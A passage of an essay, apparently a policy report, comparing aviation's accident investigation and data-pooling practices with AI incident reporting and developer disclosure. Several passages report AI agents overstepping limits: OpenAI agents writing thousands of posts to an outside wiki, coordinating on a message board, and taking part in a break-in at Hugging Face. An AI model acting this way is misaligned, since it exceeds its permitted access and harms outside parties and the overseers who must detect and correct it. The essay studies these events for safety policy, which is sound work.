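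The immunity covers individual workers, who can report without their employer's permission. AI has no close equivalent. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, OpenAI set out how it would investigate and disclose misalignment, and released six reports. These disclosures are useful to rivals, but OpenAI decides what they include. Eleven days earlier, it had acknowledged that it failed to disclose that its agents had written to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 of the agents' posts on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

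With a system like NASA's, someone on the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May could have reported it without asking a manager. Employees might value that protection, given the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, though, because many thousands of pilots fly similar routes, while perhaps a dozen people at one company have seen a given model misbehave. Removing names from a report might not hide who filed it, or even which developer it was about.

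### Boeing's batteries and the Airbus A350

Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, so when one loses an order, the other usually wins it. That makes them a harder test than United and TWA of whether rivals will cooperate on safety.

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery overheated. Both batteries were lithium-ion, which are lighter than nickel-cadmium batteries for the same energy but can burn fiercely if a cell short-circuits. The FAA grounded the American 787s, and other regulators followed until all 50 in service were grounded.

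Airbus was about to start flight tests of the A350, its competitor to the 787. The A350 also had lithium-ion batteries, although from a different manufacturer. On 15 February, Airbus announced that it would deliver the aircraft with nickel-cadmium batteries instead. It said it was still confident in its own design, but investigators had not found the cause of the 787 fires, and Airbus did not want to risk a delay.

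Airbus made this decision within a month of the grounding, using public information and apparently without help from Boeing. Its main danger was that regulators might change the rules for lithium-ion batteries just as it was seeking approval for the A350. Like the drug companies in 1962, Airbus was threatened more by how regulators might respond to a rival's failure than by frightened customers.

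Boeing put more insulation between the 787 battery's cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box with a vent to the outside, and the FAA let the plane fly again in April 2013. The NTSB's final report in late 2014 found that a short circuit in one cell had overheated the others, which Boeing's safety assessment had assumed would not happen. Other makers could then check whether they had made the same assumption. Airbus later went back to lithium-ion batteries.

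Not every warning has this effect. In 2011 a lithium-ion battery burned in a Cessna business jet on the ground, and the FAA ordered owners to replace that type of battery. Boeing still delivered its first 787s that autumn with the batteries that later failed.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

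On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. But their written report left out much of what had happened, and the mechanics did not find the fault. The next morning the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing 189 people. As with TWA Flight 514, the crew had learned too little from an earlier near miss, but this time both crews worked for the same airline.

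Boeing then told airlines how to respond to the fault, and the FAA made the instructions compulsory, but the aircraft kept flying. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same program activated, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other regulators.

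Airbus executives mostly avoided criticising Boeing in public. After a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight in 2024, Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said he was not happy about his competitor's problems because they were bad for the whole industry. But when the owner of British Airways announced in June 2019 that it intended to buy 200 of the grounded 737 MAX aircraft, Airbus publicly asked for a chance to compete for the order.

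Airbus delivered 863 aircraft that year and Boeing 380, after the two had delivered almost equal numbers in 2018. Most of the gap arose because Boeing could not deliver its grounded aircraft. A few airlines switched to Airbus, including the Saudi carrier flyadeal, but most could not because Airbus had already sold several years' production of its equivalent, the A320 family. In the worked example's terms, G was small in the short run even though the two companies compete fiercely.

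Boeing also had a chance to learn from an Airbus incident. In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, the kind that later gave false readings to MCAS, froze in place. The flight computers relied on the two that agreed and pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. European regulators issued an emergency order within weeks, and German investigators published their findings.

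The two designs differed, and nobody appears to have established whether the MCAS engineers considered the Lufthansa case. But that case showed, four years before the Lion Air crash, that false readings from these sensors could make a computer fly an airliner towards the ground. The emergency order applied to Airbus aircraft, so Boeing did not have to act on it.

After the second MAX crash, regulators tried to apply the lessons more widely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault within seconds. In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA check whether the designs of other airliners relied on similar assumptions about pilots. In 2020 Congress required makers to tell the FAA more about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. It did so partly because the FAA had relied on Boeing for information about MCAS and Boeing staff had misled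 it, as the company admitted in a settlement with prosecutors.

The details of Boeing's fix stayed private. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, sued for technical documents about the redesigned aircraft, but in 2023 a federal appeals court let the FAA withhold them as confidential business information. Airbus could still read what Boeing had got wrong, which is mostly what a competitor with a different design needs to know for safety.

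### Titanium with false papers

In 2024 Boeing and Airbus had the same problem. Spirit AeroSystems, an American company that built large sections of aircraft for both, had received titanium with falsified certificates of origin. The metal had come from China through several intermediaries. One company in the supply chain became suspicious of the metal's appearance and paperwork, and another noticed small holes from corrosion.

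Spirit told both Boeing and Airbus about the titanium in January. It removed the suspect parts from production and ran more than 1,000 tests, which indicated that the metal was sound despite its faulty papers. Boeing reported the matter to the FAA. The public learned of it from the New York Times in June. Some of the titanium was in Boeing 737 MAXs and 787s and Airbus A220s, and both makers said that aircraft already flying were safe.

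Spirit's position resembled Irregular's in 2026. A supplier that has sold the same defect to two rivals can warn both without either needing to trust the other, and it has a strong reason to do so because it may be liable to both. Spirit no longer connects the two companies, because Boeing has since bought it, mainly to improve its own production quality, and Airbus has taken over the plants that made Airbus parts.

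### Who investigates, and who must act

Governments investigate air crashes under international rules, so Boeing did not decide how much the public learned about the MAX crashes. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which is maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, through a body independent of its aviation regulator. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline and the manufacturer. The lead investigators should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final report, within a year if possible.

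Boeing's engineers could advise on the investigations of the 737 MAX crashes, while Airbus had to wait for the reports. Neither maker had to negotiate with the other over access. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law supports this by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts. The NTSB also bars lawyers from representing companies in its investigations.

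After the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI chose its own investigators and limited the period they could examine. Under GovAI's proposal for independent AI investigations, the developer would not choose the investigators.

Once investigators find a fault, a regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or ground every aircraft of a given design. Directives are public, so competitors can read them, but as the Lufthansa case shows, they do not usually bind competitors with different designs.

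Regulators need a broader rule to make other manufacturers check their own aircraft. In July 1996 the fuel tank of a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off New York, killing 230 people. Nearly five years later, the FAA told the makers of all large airliners flying in the United States, including Airbus, to search their own fuel systems for anything that might ignite vapour. This was the aviation equivalent of the European order to check every synthesised medicine for nitrosamines.

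### Pooling data before a crash

The 1996 explosion and another crash that year, which killed 110 people, led a White House commission to call for an 80 percent cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which grew out of that effort, includes the FAA, NASA, airlines, unions and manufacturers, among them Boeing and Airbus. Its members study past accidents, work out which measures would prevent the most deaths, and agree to adopt them voluntarily. Typical measures include new cockpit warnings and changes in pilot training.

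Since 2007 the team has also been able to use a pooled-data programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Airlines contribute their employees' safety reports and recordings from ordinary flights. MITRE, a non-profit that works for the government, holds the data and removes identifying details. An airline can compare its record with the industry's but cannot look up a named competitor. The FAA has agreed not to punish anyone based on the data. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, an essay on what AI could learn from airlines, explains that analysts can use such data to notice when landings on a particular runway are becoming riskier, for example because aircraft are arriving too fast.

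Pooling records helps most with events as rare as the 2026 break-ins. A neutral body with every developer's test records might have noticed the pattern in spring. But AI developers give up more by pooling test records than airlines do by pooling landing speeds, because a record of a model's test run can show how capable the next product will be.

According to the FAA, the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. The FAA attributes the fall to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, though supporters often credit the team with all of it. Large airliners crash so seldom that one or two accidents can noticeably change the figure, and a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, just after the period ended. The team's work also began after an unusually bad year, so some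 improvement was likely anyway.

Warning systems that tell pilots they are about to hit the ground show how hard it is to divide the credit for safety improvements. The FAA ordered airlines to install the first version after the crash of Flight 514. The FAA says these systems have helped cut such accidents, once the leading type of fatal crash, from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The team promoted the later version, which contains a map of the terrain, but engineers had invented it and the FAA had begun requiring it. Nobody can measure how much the team added, because we don't know what would have happened without it.

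### Evidence that companies learn from others' failures

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, analysed the accidents and incidents of American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They found that airlines whose earlier problems had more varied causes generally went on to have lower accident rates. They think varied causes force a company to investigate more deeply, whereas a run of similar ones makes it easy to blame the pilot each time.

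This benefit went mainly to specialised airlines. Airlines with more complex operations learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. If the same holds for AI, a frontier developer with many products might gain more from a rival's report than a small company would. But the airlines in the study could already learn from the NTSB's reports, so the study provides little evidence about companies that have to ask each other for the facts.

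Rocket programmes resemble aircraft programmes more closely, because few organisations build rockets and each failure is expensive. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit from 1957 to 2004. They found that an organisation's chance of a successful launch improved more after failures, whether its own or others', than after successes. Organisations also retained lessons from failure longer than lessons from success, and learned more from large failures than from small ones.

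That last result is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from near misses. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank and hit one of its boosters. The mission ended safely and NASA kept flying, even though it had run a model near-miss system for airlines for more than a quarter of a century. Three months later foam struck Columbia's wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return and killed its crew of seven.

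Companies may also learn because a rival's crash costs them money. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found the same two effects that appear in other industries. After a crash, the shares of airlines that flew many of the same routes as the airline involved did relatively well, which suggests that passengers switched to them. Airlines with little overlap lost value, which suggests that some people flew less.

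### OpenAI's comparison with aviation

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named the FAA and the NTSB as models on the same day in September 2026 that the company's policy chief cited airlines as a precedent for cooperation. "I do think that some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology," Altman said, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), and he promised that the industry would learn as much as it could from each accident.

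Altman is right that aviation became safer by studying its accidents. But the two agencies he named are a regulator that can ground a fleet and an investigator that is independent of the companies. The standards body that OpenAI is planning with Google and Anthropic would have no government oversight. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September) calls for common protocols for reporting incidents, which aviation also has, but such protocols don't settle who investigates incidents or who can order a rival to check its own systems.

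Crashes are also very hard to hide, because passengers die, wreckage is left on the ground, and a government opens an inquiry within hours. The victims of an AI break-in may notice nothing, as some did in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that even OpenAI's staff did not act on every warning sign they saw. For AI, a duty to keep and search test records would have to come before any investigation, because otherwise investigators would rarely know there was something to investigate.

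Aircraft makers hold back when a rival's aircraft fails mainly because customers can't switch quickly. An airline that gives up on Boeing must wait years for an Airbus and retrain its pilots, while an AI developer's customers face no such delay. The small number of aircraft makers matters less, because two companies that compete for every order have plenty of reason to welcome each other's failures.

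An airliner also stays in service for decades, so a report published two years after a fire, like the one on the 787's batteries, still reaches engineers working with the same design. Developers replace frontier models much sooner, so an AI investigator would do best to focus on test environments and training methods, where lessons last longer. AI incidents may also be hard to classify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that new abilities can appear after a model's release and produce kinds of incident that nobody anticipated.

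Aviation investigators can usually explain a crash in physical terms, such as a shorted cell or a frozen sensor. OpenAI and its outside investigators could reconstruct what the agents did in July, but it is much harder to explain reliably why a model acts as it does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) acknowledges how hard it is to make a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

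The FAA also does a lot before any accident happens. Boeing could not sell the 787 until the agency had certified its design. Certification missed the battery fault and later MCAS, but it catches many other problems. AFP's *AIリスクに警鐘、航空業界や原子力発電所級の管理訴え オープンAI元社員* (2026) reports that in October a former OpenAI employee called for the AI industry to adopt layers of protection like those in aviation and nuclear power to avoid a catastrophe. The former employee drew a more demanding lesson from aviation than Altman did.

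An industry can learn from an accident only if it and everyone else survive it. Even the worst plane crash kills hundreds of people, and investigators start work the next day. Altman listed "loss-of-control accidents" among the things the world should fear from AI, and an accident of that kind might not be survivable. AI developers would therefore need to learn from near misses like the United crew's, which is possible only if somebody shares them in time.
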